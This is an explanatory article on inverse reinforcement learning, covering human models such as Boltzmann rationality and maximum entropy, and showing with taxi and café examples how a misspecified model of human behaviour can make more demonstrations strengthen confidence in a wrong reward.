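# Why more demonstrations can strengthen a wrong reward when the model of human behaviour is mistaken

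## How does a machine infer a reward from what people do?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. A machine observes a person's choices and looks for a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or step a number representing how much the person values it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine instead starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Economists do something similar, called revealed preference, when they infer a shopper's tastes from what the shopper buys.

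To infer what a person wants from what they do, a machine needs an assumption about how wants produce behaviour. This assumption is called the human model, or in some papers the behavioural model. People plan badly, forget things and overlook options, while the human models in common use are short formulas, so there is always some mismatch. Because of this mismatch, observing more behaviour sometimes makes the machine more confident in a reward that the person does not have, instead of correcting the error.

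### States, actions and rewards

A taxi driver is taking a passenger across a city. The cab's state is the stretch of road it is on and the passenger's destination. In each state, the driver has a few possible actions, such as turning left, turning right or going straight on. A policy specifies the action the driver takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The reward function scores every step, for example by subtracting one point for each minute and three for each toll. The states, actions and reward function, together with a description of how actions lead from one state to the next, make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

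Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps off counts for about a third of its face value. The return of a trip is the discounted sum of its rewards:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The human models below also use Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

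A machine could instead copy the driver without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of copying described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), trains the machine to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. If a bridge closes, the copied turns lead to a barrier, but a reward function that weighs minutes, tolls and awkward turns still ranks the remaining routes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy useless while leaving the reward function as good as it was. However, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can fit several rewards, which may rank actions differently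 in another environment.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish engineers who use IRL to imitate behaviour from researchers who use it to learn what the demonstrator actually wants. A false reward is good enough for imitation if it produces the right behaviour, but not for a machine that is supposed to serve the person's preferences in situations the person never demonstrated.

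### Three human models

Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for it. Their human model was optimality: the person follows a policy with the highest possible expected return. In symbols, the policy π maximises

E[ R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ]

or, put differently, in every state the person picks an action with the largest Q(s, a). Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and that set is embarrassingly large. It always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since a person who cares about nothing cannot go wrong. Optimality is also brittle. If the driver misses one turning, the driver's true reward no longer fits the data at all.

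Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for mistakes. In their human model, which most later papers call Boltzmann-rational, better actions are more likely but never certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b)), summing over all actions b

The rationality parameter is β. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. Under this formula, people often make mistakes that lose little reward and rarely make ones that lose a lot, which is at least roughly how people behave.

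The remaining standard model comes out of work on actual taxi drivers. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to whole routes, not to single turns, with the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They got there from the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions that match the drivers' average behaviour (so many miles of motorway, so many hard left turns), take the one that commits itself to nothing further. Two years later Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, extended the idea to settings where chance events reveal themselves along the way, so that a driver cannot react to a traffic jam before meeting it. In the discounted form that later papers use, the person maximises

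E[ Σ γᵗ (Rₜ + α·H(π(· | sₜ))) ]

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is, and α is the weight on it. Setting α to 1, one can compute the resulting policy backwards from the end of the trip:

Qsoft(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Vsoft(next state)]

Vsoft(s) = log Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a)), summing over all actions a

π(a | s) = exp(Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s))

If one replaces the log-sum-exp in the middle line with a plain maximum, the recursion becomes the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

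A small example in the 2008 paper shows how the last two models differ. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two of them share their first stretch of road, and the third branches off at once. In the route-level model, each route has probability one third. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the driver first chooses between two equally good roads, so the lone route has probability one half and the other two have a quarter each. Now suppose a driver really does take the lone route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A learner using the Boltzmann-rational model concludes that the driver is indifferent between the routes, while a learner using the route-level model concludes from the same data that the driver values the lone route more than either of the others, by log 2, or about 0.69 units of reward.

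One way to compare models of human behaviour is to test how well they predict it. In 2008, Ziebart's group reported such a test using GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles, with 22 features describing road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On withheld trips, the most likely route under their model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-level Boltzmann model and 72.4% for a simple guess at the fastest route. The gap between the two human models is small, but the more important limitation is that nobody knew the drivers' true rewards, so the test could measure only how well each model predicted routes. Steinhardt and Evans warn on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, that machine learning is good at predicting what can be observed but offers much less assurance about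 a model's hidden quantities, which include the reward.

### From one choice to a reward

Inverting a human model takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the driver, with an empty cab, reaches a fork between the toll motorway and the free local road. The learner considers only two reward functions. Under "hurry", the motorway is worth 2 units more than the local road, and under "thrift" it is worth 1 unit less. The driver takes the motorway.

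With the Boltzmann-rational model and β = 1, the probability of that choice is e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, if the driver is in a hurry. If the driver is thrifty it is 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Maximum likelihood picks whichever reward makes the observed choice most probable, so it returns "hurry" and nothing else. Bayesian updating keeps both rewards and reweights them. The learner starts with a prior, its probabilities before seeing the choice, and applies Bayes' rule:

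P(reward | choice) = P(choice | reward) × P(reward) / P(choice)

If the learner starts by giving each reward a probability of one half, its posterior probability for "hurry" after seeing the choice is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

That 77% depends heavily on the learner's assumed value of β. With β = 5, which means that drivers hardly ever pick the worse road, the same turn onto the motorway would have raised the posterior to 99%. With β = 0, it would have left the posterior at one half.

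If the learner may consider any reward difference d between the two roads, maximum likelihood gives an infinite estimate of d from a single choice of the motorway. The probability of that choice is 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), which keeps rising as d rises. A prior against extreme rewards prevents this, and so does a record in which the driver sometimes takes each road. If the driver takes the motorway on eight trips out of ten, the best-fitting d is log 4 divided by β, which is about 1.39 when β is 1 and half that when β is 2. Behaviour of this kind determines only the product of β and d.

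Both methods scale to long records. In their taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues used maximum likelihood, adjusting the weight on each road feature until the model's expected mileage on each kind of road matched the mileage in the data. Ramachandran and Amir sampled reward functions from the posterior. They also proved that the policy that is optimal for the posterior's average reward has the smallest expected loss. This holds for any posterior, including one produced by a mistaken model of human behaviour.

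### Choices from a set

Demonstrations are only one kind of evidence. People also correct robots, compare two attempts, give instructions, or reach for the off switch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, fit all of these into a single formula by treating each as a choice from a set of options. Their framework needs two ingredients besides the reward. One is the choice set C, the options the person was in fact choosing among. The other is a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the reward function can score it. When each option corresponds to one course of action, the probability that the person picks option c is

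P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′))), summing over all options c′ in C

For a demonstration, C is every trajectory (a complete course of states and actions) the person could have shown, and ψ leaves each one unchanged. In a world without chance events, this is the route-level model of 2008. If the choice set contains single actions instead, and the exponent uses Q-values, it becomes Ramachandran and Amir's model. For a correction, such as pushing a robot arm aside, C is every push the person could have given, and ψ turns each push into the robot's planned path, smoothly bent to pass through the new point. Switching the robot off is a choice between "off" and doing nothing, where ψ turns "off" into the path so far followed by standing still. A person who switches the robot off has revealed that they prefer it standing still to whatever it was about to do.

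Comparisons are the easiest case. The person sees two trajectories and picks one, so the sum has two terms:

P(first over second) = exp(β·r₁) / (exp(β·r₁) + exp(β·r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, and it is the same calculation as at the motorway fork. It has become important well beyond robotics because, as Sun and van der Schaar explain, writing text is a decision process without a given reward, and developers commonly use one learned from people's preferences between answers.

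Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by considering a person who settles for "good enough", so that on average their choice falls short of the best option by some fixed amount. Of all the distributions with that average shortfall, the formula gives the one that makes the fewest other assumptions about how the person chooses. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. The formula is a sensible default for someone whose errors have no particular pattern, but human errors often do have one.

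Larian and colleagues used this framework in 2026 to compare types of feedback. They found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward the most when the learner had a budget of five queries, but comparisons did when queries were unlimited. A few demonstrations can narrow down the reward a lot because each one counts as evidence against every trajectory the person did not show. However, the learner never saw the person consider those alternatives, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about which ones the person was choosing from can worsen the inference.

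### Where the human model can be wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the human model and how the person in fact behaves. Skalse and Abate define it with two functions. Let g be the true process that turns a person's reward into behaviour, and f the process that the learner assumes. The human model is misspecified whenever f and g differ. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R′ for which

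f(R′) = g(R)

where R is the person's true reward. R′ accounts for the behaviour perfectly and can still be the wrong reward. (Where no reward fits exactly, the learner ends up with the best-fitting one.) This is a different trouble from the ambiguity that Ng and Russell ran into. When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, a Bayesian learner can at least keep them all in its posterior, but under misspecification it may drop the true reward altogether.

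The taxi driver example illustrates most of the ways a model of behaviour can be wrong. The model may assume the wrong noise level: a learner that assumes a high β will infer a preference for detours from a tired driver's missed turnings. It may also assume the wrong planning horizon, for example that the driver plans the whole trip when the driver thinks only two junctions ahead. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on simulated agents that looked only a limited number of steps ahead, and it recovered rewards better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. However, they set the lookahead only slightly short of the full horizon and did not measure how much the mismatch itself reduced accuracy.

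People's mistaken beliefs about the world are another source of error. If a driver wrongly thinks the bridge is shut and goes the long way round, a learner that has the bridge recorded as open will attribute the detour to something the driver likes about the longer route. Or the driver may never have thought of the side street that the learner counts as a rejected option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, add that people behave differently when they are teaching. A driver showing a trainee the route may exaggerate every manoeuvre.

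Finally, the learner's list of reward features may leave out what the person cares about. Suppose the driver avoids one street because a former partner lives on it. If the learner's only features are speed limits, lane counts and turn types, it will use those to explain the driver's choice. It may then learn a penalty for narrow roads and apply it in every other city where it drives.

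## What happens to the learner's beliefs as demonstrations accumulate?

More data reduces the effect of occasional mistakes in the demonstrations, but it doesn't correct a systematic mistake in how the learner interprets them. A hundred further trips will outweigh a taxi driver's one missed turning. They won't help if the learner misreads every trip in the same way, because it will misread the new ones too.

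Discussions of this problem often run together three claims that need different assumptions:

- More data may fail to remove the error. All this takes is a gap between the true reward and the best-fitting reward, which is the reward that predicts the person's behaviour best under the learner's human model.
- The learner may grow more confident in a wrong reward. For this, the learner must keep track of its own uncertainty, count each demonstration as fresh evidence, and have available some wrong reward that predicts the behaviour better than the true one does.
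- The learner's decisions may get worse. This can happen even to a learner with no measure of confidence. However, the best-fitting reward must recommend a different action from the true reward, and the learner must have been deciding better at some earlier point, thanks to a good prior or to luck.

### Two cafés

A near café is one step away, and a visit there is worth 1 to a certain person. A far café is three steps away and worth 2. When choosing, the person multiplies a reward by 0.6 for every step of delay, so the near café counts for 0.6 and the far one for 2 × 0.6³, or 0.432. On reflection the same person would endorse a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the near café worth 0.95 and the far one 1.71. By their own considered view they should walk on, and mostly they don't. If their choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 5, apart from the short-sighted discounting, then

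P(near) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (0.6 − 0.432))) ≈ 0.70

An assistant watches these choices so that it can later pick a café on the person's behalf. It knows the distances, the value of the near café and the correct β. The only thing it has to learn is v, the value of the far café. Its one mistake is to assume that the person chooses with the discount factor of 0.95. To account for a near café that wins 70% of the time, it needs a value of v for which

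0.95 − 0.95³ × v = 0.6 − 0.432

and the solution is v ≈ 0.91. The assistant concludes that the person likes the far café slightly less than the near one, when in fact they like it twice as much.

This example rests on the assumption that the person's reflective view is the one that counts. Choices between cafés can't show whether a discount factor of 0.6 is a mistake or a taste. If it is a taste, the assistant should take the person to the near café.

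### Where the estimate settles

Suppose the assistant considers only two values of v, the true value, 2, and a wrong one, 0.91. If v were 2, the assistant's model of the human would assign a probability of only 0.021 to choosing the near café, because someone who discounts at 0.95 and likes the far café that much should hardly ever stop early. If v were 0.91, the probability would be 0.698. Each near choice therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.91 by about 33, while each far choice divides them by about 3.2.

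On a logarithmic scale these multiplications become additions. In natural-log units, called nats, a near choice adds 3.49 to the log odds of the false hypothesis and a far choice subtracts 1.18. The average gain per demonstration is

0.698 × 3.49 − 0.302 × 1.18 ≈ 2.08 nats

The same calculation works for any pair of rewards. The KL divergence from real behaviour to a reward's predictions is

KL(real ‖ R) = Σ real(x) · log( real(x) / P(x | R) ), summing over all choices x

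It is zero when the reward predicts the person's choice frequencies exactly, and large when the reward gives a low probability to something the person often does. For two rewards R and R′, the average gain in log odds per demonstration is the difference between their divergences:

average gain of R′ over R = KL(real ‖ R) − KL(real ‖ R′)

In the café example, the divergence is 2.08 for the true value and zero for 0.91, so each demonstration adds an average of 2.08 nats to the log odds in favour of 0.91. By the law of large numbers, the total gain after n independent demonstrations is close to n times this average. The log odds therefore grow roughly linearly, and the odds grow exponentially. The prior contributes only a fixed amount. Prior odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the truth are worth 4.6 nats, and a little over two average demonstrations are enough to cancel them. With enough demonstrations,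 the learner favours the reward with the smallest divergence over every other.

Statisticians worked this out long before anyone applied it to rewards. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under a wrong model the posterior ends up inside a set that depends on the model, the real distribution of the data and the values the prior allows. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate also converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not be the quantity the analyst wants. In a review of White's later monograph, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes replacing the goal of convergence to the truth with convergence to the best approximation to it.

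A more flexible reward function does not help by itself. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves that the posterior still gathers near the points of smallest KL divergence when the model has infinitely many parameters. Extra flexibility can bring the predictions closer to the person's behaviour. In the café example, however, the error is in the discount factor, which the assistant treats as fixed, and a value of 0.91 already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly.

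The result depends on which values the prior rules out. If the assistant had to choose between 2 and 3, the same demonstrations would make it certain of 2, the true value, because a value of 3 predicts even fewer near visits. It would reach the truth despite its wrong human model because the prior included no false value that fit the demonstrations better.

The best-fitting reward also depends on the situations in which the learner watches the person. If the far café is five steps away instead of three, the person picks the near one about 90% of the time, and the best-fitting value of the far café drops from 0.91 to 0.65, though the person likes it as much as before. If half the demonstrations come from each layout, the best-fitting value is about 0.83, which doesn't reproduce the choice frequencies in either layout. So two assistants with the same human model can become certain of different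 values if they watch the same person in different neighbourhoods.

A recent analysis separates the part of the error that data can remove from the part that it cannot. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. With a correctly modelled expert, the reward lost by acting on the learned reward shrinks towards zero as demonstrations accumulate. They then let the expert act on a reward somewhat different from the true one and obtain a bound with an extra term:

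loss ≲ (estimation error, shrinking with data) + (the expert's own shortfall)

Adding demonstrations never reduces the extra term. The result is still fairly reassuring if the expert is nearly right, since the learned reward then performs about as well as the expert. But the result assumes that one slightly wrong reward explains the expert's behaviour in every available environment. The café person's choices violate that assumption, because the value that explains them changes with the distance.

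### Confidence around the wrong value

Now let the assistant consider every possible value of v, starting from a flat prior. After many visits its posterior is approximately a bell curve centred near 0.91. The width of the curve depends on how quickly the fit deteriorates as v moves away from the best-fitting value. In this example the KL divergence has a curvature of 3.87 at its lowest point, so after n visits

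posterior standard deviation ≈ 1 / √(3.87 n) ≈ 0.51 / √n

After 100 visits the standard deviation is about 0.05, and the true value of 2 is about 21 standard deviations from the centre. After 10,000 visits the standard deviation is about 0.005, and the true value is over 200 standard deviations away. The formula for the standard deviation does not include the distance between 0.91 and 2. The posterior narrows because the data sharply favour 0.91 over nearby values such as 0.87 and 0.95, and it would narrow at the same rate if 0.91 were correct.

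The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that, with a correct model and enough data, the posterior is close to a normal distribution, and a 95% credible set (a region holding 95% of the posterior probability) contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated experiments. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a more general result. Under a wrong model, the posterior is still close to a normal distribution, now centred near the best-fitting value, but a 95% credible set is no longer guaranteed to contain even that value in about 95% of repeated experiments.

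The curvature of the KL divergence sets the width of the learner's posterior. Under a correct model, this width matches how much the estimate varies from one sample to the next, but under a wrong model the two can differ. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a learner who assumes that measurements have a variance of 1. If the real standard deviation is 3, the posterior is too narrow, and the learner's nominal 95% set contains the best-fitting mean only about 49% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the posterior is too wide, and the set contains that mean practically always.

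In the café example as first described, the width happens to be right because the assistant's model reproduces the choice frequency exactly and the choices are independent. The standard deviation of 0.05 therefore correctly measures how much the estimate would vary between samples of 100 visits. But suppose the person decides on Monday and repeats that choice until Friday. The assistant then counts five pieces of evidence a week when there is only one. After 20 weeks it still reports a standard deviation of 0.05, but the estimate actually varies by about 0.11. Its 95% sets contain 0.91 about 62% of the time and almost never contain 2.

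White showed that standard significance tests become invalid when the model is wrong, and supplied more general statistics that allow for this. These statistics correct the width of the uncertainty range but don't move its centre. An assistant that used them would accurately report that it had estimated the best-fitting value to within about 0.11, but that value would still be less than half the true one.

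The learner's beliefs do not always settle on a single reward. Berk noted that the limiting set may contain several points, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges. The same can happen in the café if the assistant considers only v = 2 and v = −0.97, which predict the person's behaviour equally badly, each with a divergence of 2.08. A near choice shifts the log odds by 3.85 towards −0.97, a far choice shifts them by 8.91 towards 2, and on average the shifts cancel. The log odds then wander like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Over a long record, the assistant is almost sure of one value or the other most of the time, but it never stops switching between them. Berk's later paper, *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on one point despite a wrong model.

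Near-ties occur in simulations of human bias. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, calculated how far the behaviour of simulated short-sighted and over-optimistic demonstrators diverged from the predictions of many candidate rewards. For some strengths of bias, the divergence was about the same for every candidate. A learner then gains little from each demonstration and will grow confident slowly, if at all. In one such case, with a discount factor of 0.1, the divergences were all close to zero, so the Boltzmann-rational model described the behaviour well but a learner could not use it to distinguish the rewards.

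As at the motorway fork, the assumed β controls how fast the learner becomes confident. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the café example, lowering the assumed β from 5 to 1 cuts the average evidence against the truth from 2.08 nats per visit to 0.30, but the evidence still favours the wrong reward. It also moves the best-fitting value from 0.91 down to 0.13, because if the assistant assumes more random behaviour, it must infer a stronger dislike of the far café to explain the same 70%. Tempered and coarsened updating also slow the growth of confidence, by giving the data less weight.

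All of this assumes that the learner's actions don't affect what it sees. That no longer holds once an assistant starts choosing the café, because its choices determine which experiences the person has and reacts to. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) works out the simplest case, with two actions, two candidate models and normally distributed payoffs. In each round the decision maker draws a model at random from its posterior and acts as if that model were true. If acting on either model produces results that support that model, the posterior converges to one of them, possibly the wrong one. If the results instead count against the model acted on, the posterior never converges. The paper illustrates the first case with a firm that settles permanently on one pricing rule. Which rule it settles on can depend on early luck, whereas an assistant that only watches the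 café ends up at 0.91 regardless.

### When decisions get worse

The two hypotheses are again 2 and 0.91, with prior odds of 99 to 1 for the true value. The assistant follows Ramachandran and Amir's rule and picks the café that is best under the posterior's average reward. It therefore picks the far café unless the probability of the true value falls below about 18%. Whenever it wrongly picks the near café, the person loses about 0.76 units of reward (1.71 − 0.95) by their own considered standard. The table shows averages over the visits that the assistant might observe.

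| Demonstrations | Average probability given to the truth | Chance of a wrong decision | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

A single visit cannot overturn the prior, but two near visits in a row can, and the person makes two near visits in a row 49% of the time. The dip at three visits occurs because two near visits and one far visit leave the true value with a probability of 23%, which is still enough to keep the assistant going to the far café. After ten visits, a typical record of seven near and three far puts the odds at about 12 million to one against the true value. Regret has nearly stopped rising by then, since the assistant can do no worse than pick the near café every time, but its confidence in the wrong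 value keeps growing with further visits.

The deterioration looks dramatic because the assistant started with an excellent prior. If it had started out convinced that the far café was worth about 0.5, it would have picked the near café from the beginning. The demonstrations would raise its estimate towards 0.91, which is closer to the truth, but the assistant would still choose the wrong café. More data would make it surer of a wrong value without making any decision worse.

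The bias must also be large enough to change a decision. If the person discounted at 0.8 instead of 0.6, they would choose the far café about three times in four, and the best-fitting value would be 1.37, still well below 2. The assistant would become as certain of this value as it did of 0.91. But at 1.37 it still ranks the far café above the near one, so it decides correctly. The misread evidence would even lead an assistant that had started at 0.5 to switch from the wrong café to the right one.

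The learned reward may stop producing good decisions when the surroundings change. Suppose the far café moves to eight steps away. With its true value of 2, it is still the better choice for someone who discounts at 0.95, but with a value of 1.37 it is not. The assistant now takes the person to the wrong café with great confidence, using a reward that led to perfect decisions in the old layout. A learned reward is supposed to be useful in places where nobody has given demonstrations, so good decisions in the original setting are weak evidence that the reward is right.

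Data can also help at first and then do harm. Suppose the person values a window seat at 1, but also returns to the same seat out of habit, and the assistant's human model has no place for habit. Each visit then looks, on average, like evidence for a value of 3. Suppose too that the noise is normally distributed and that the assistant starts from a guess of 0 which carries as much weight as ten visits. After n visits its estimate is, on average,

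estimate = 3n / (n + 10)

After five visits the estimate is exactly right. After 20 it is 2, which is as far off as the original guess. It then slowly approaches 3, where the error would be twice that of the original guess. The posterior's standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n + 10), so the assistant is much less confident after five visits, when its estimate is right, than after 500.

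Suppose a window seat is worth 1 to the person, and reserving one costs 0.5 on quiet days and 2.5 on busy days. With no data, the assistant never reserves, so the person loses 0.5 on each quiet day. From the third visit to the fiftieth, if we use the average estimate, the assistant correctly reserves only on quiet days. After that it also starts reserving on busy days, paying 2.5 for a seat worth 1. A developer who tested the assistant after ten or twenty visits would see a clear improvement over no data and might reasonably expect more data to help further. But the earlier decisions were good because the errors in the prior and the human model had opposite effects on the estimate, and with enough data the prior no longer affects it.

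A well-known theorem, usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, guarantees that free information never makes a rational decision maker worse off in expectation. But the decision maker computes that expectation with its own model, which is wrong here. The café assistant believes that if the far café is worth 2, the probability of two near visits in a row is about one in 2,200. The real probability is nearly one in two. Before seeing any visits, the assistant expects that watching two will improve its decision by an average of about 0.0005 units of reward, but watching them actually lowers the person's reward by 0.37. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only the benefit the assistant expects. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, working in Berk's setting, identify a way in which a lone learner with a wrong model may even gain by departing from Bayes' rule.

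### What experiments have measured

The café figures are calculated, not measured. Few published experiments plot reward error or regret against the number of demonstrations when the model of human behaviour is wrong, and those that do cover only parts of the curve.

The closest match comes from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020), which simulated a demonstrator who was still learning the task and an observer who assumed a fixed policy. The demonstrator moved around a grid of 25 squares with one hole and two rewarding squares, each worth between 0 and 4. That gave 25 possible rewards and a prior probability of 4% for the true one. Across 150 simulations, the observer's average posterior probability for the true reward was barely above 4% after 181 trajectories. The result was about the same in another 150 simulations with the opposite mistake,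 where the observer assumed that a demonstrator with a fixed policy was learning.

This is good evidence that the error can persist after many demonstrations. It is weaker evidence about how confident the observers became, because the average could be near 4% if they stayed unsure in every run, or if they became certain of a wrong reward in most runs and of the right one in a few. The second seems more likely after 181 trajectories. The probability of the exact true reward also doesn't measure how much worse the observer's decisions would have been, since nearly the same route may be best under some of the other 24 rewards.

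Giles and Chan also scored each trajectory separately, and these scores rose over time. The earliest trajectories misled the observer most, and later ones became more informative as the demonstrator settled into the behaviour the observer expected. So a human model can become less wrong during data collection, a possibility the café example leaves out. Giles and Chan say this justifies letting people practise before recording their demonstrations. They also found that the observer did not need an exact account of the learning process. For one type of learner in the middle of the range they tested, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% under most of the wrong settings they tried.

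Other studies from that period fix the amount of data and vary the human model. In the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, the learner infers the reward from five responses, so the results show the effect of each bias only when data is scarce. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in the gridworld tests of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, calculated the biased demonstrator's exact behaviour instead of sampling it, so the inferred reward is the one a learner would reach with unlimited data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that inference under a wrong human model can be worse than keeping the prior. This shows that data can do harm, but not how the learner's beliefs change as data accumulates.

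For mild errors, the 2026 result by Villin and colleagues predicts that this path will fall and then flatten out above zero. Their bound limits how large the loss can be but does not force it to rise. To find a rising curve like the one in the café table, an experimenter would have to start the learner with a prior that already leads to good decisions and keep recording regret well after the estimate seems to have settled.

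## Which wrong human models still lead to the right reward?

A human model can be wrong without misleading the learner. The café assistant still chose the right café for a person with a discount factor of 0.8, although it undervalued the far one. Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless for each of the three standard human models. They assume unlimited data, so that any error left in the reward comes from the human model rather than from too few demonstrations.

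### Two standards for a right reward

Skalse and Abate use two standards for a correct learned reward, and neither requires it to have the same values as the true reward. Under the weaker standard, the learned reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward. Under the stronger one, it must rank all policies the same way, including bad policies and policies that choose at random.

Suppose a driver values three routes at 10, 6 and 0, and a learner estimates those values as 10, 2 and 0. The order of the routes is the same in both cases. But the driver would rather take the middle route than toss a coin between the best and the worst, which is worth 5 on average, while under the learned reward the coin toss scores higher than the middle route. The learned reward therefore meets the weaker standard, which requires only the same best policy, but not the stronger one, which requires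 the same ranking of all policies. This matters when the best policy is unavailable and the machine has to choose between a safe option and a gamble.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when three kinds of change can turn one into the other. One is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Another is to move reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The last is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ to every state and adds the discounted change in that number to each step:

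R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trip these additions cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting point.

As before, f is the assumed human model, g is the person's real behaviour, and R′ is the reward the learner ends up with. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R′ always meets the chosen standard, provided that f would have worked had it been correct and that the person never does anything f rules out under every reward. It follows that an error is harmless exactly when

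g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is a change of reward that the standard permits. In words, the person must behave just as the assumed model predicts for some equivalent reward.

### What each human model can get wrong

For a learner that uses the Boltzmann-rational model, Theorem 3.1 gives two conditions for recovering the optimal policies. In every state s, the person's policy π must satisfy

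π(a | s) > 0 for every action a

argmax π(a | s) = argmax Q\*(s, a)

where argmax means the set of actions with the largest value and Q\* is the Q-function computed from the true reward. In other words, the person takes every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Nothing else about the mistakes matters. The driver may choose the worst road more often than the second-best one, or be careful at one junction and careless at the next. If a person's behaviour breaks these conditions, there is at least one reward that the learner would get wrong.

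Both conditions are slightly stricter than necessary in practice. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as merely rare, which would make the first condition unnecessary. The second condition fails if two roads are equally good and the driver takes one of them 51% of the time, because the learner then concludes that only that road is optimal, but acting on this conclusion still gives the driver an optimal route.

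The café person meets the first condition, since they visit both cafés, but fails the second. By their own considered standard the far café is better, yet they choose the near one 70% of the time. With a discount factor of d, the near café counts for d and the far one for 2d³, so the person chooses the far café more often only if d is above 1/√2, or about 0.71. If the far café is five steps away, the threshold rises to about 0.84. A person with a discount factor of 0.8 therefore meets the condition in one neighbourhood and fails it in the other. (If the person's impatience is a taste and not a mistake, they meet the condition everywhere, and it is the assistant's model that fails it, because it has the wrong discount factor.)

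Recovering the full ranking is much harder. By Theorem 3.2, the Boltzmann-rational model recovers it only if the model's sole error is in β. As at the motorway fork, behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward. If the true β is 1 and the learner assumes 5, it infers a reward one fifth of the true size, up to the other two permitted changes, and the ranking stays the same. The person's β may depend on their reward, as it would if they tried harder when more was at stake, but it must be the same in every state.

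A driver who sometimes loses concentration shows the gap between the two standards. On each trip the driver chooses between two roads. Being quicker is worth 2 units and being smoother is worth 1, so a road with both advantages leads by 3 units and a road that is only quicker leads by 1. With β = 1, the driver takes the quicker road 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. Suppose that on a fifth of all trips the driver isn't paying attention and chooses either road with equal probability. The figures drop to 86% and 68%. The better road is still the more common choice, so the learner gets the best policy right. But to reproduce the new figures with β = 1, the learner has to infer leads of 1.83 and 0.78, which make speed worth 1.30 and smoothness 0.53. The ratio is now about 2.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. A different β would rescale both values without changing their ratio.

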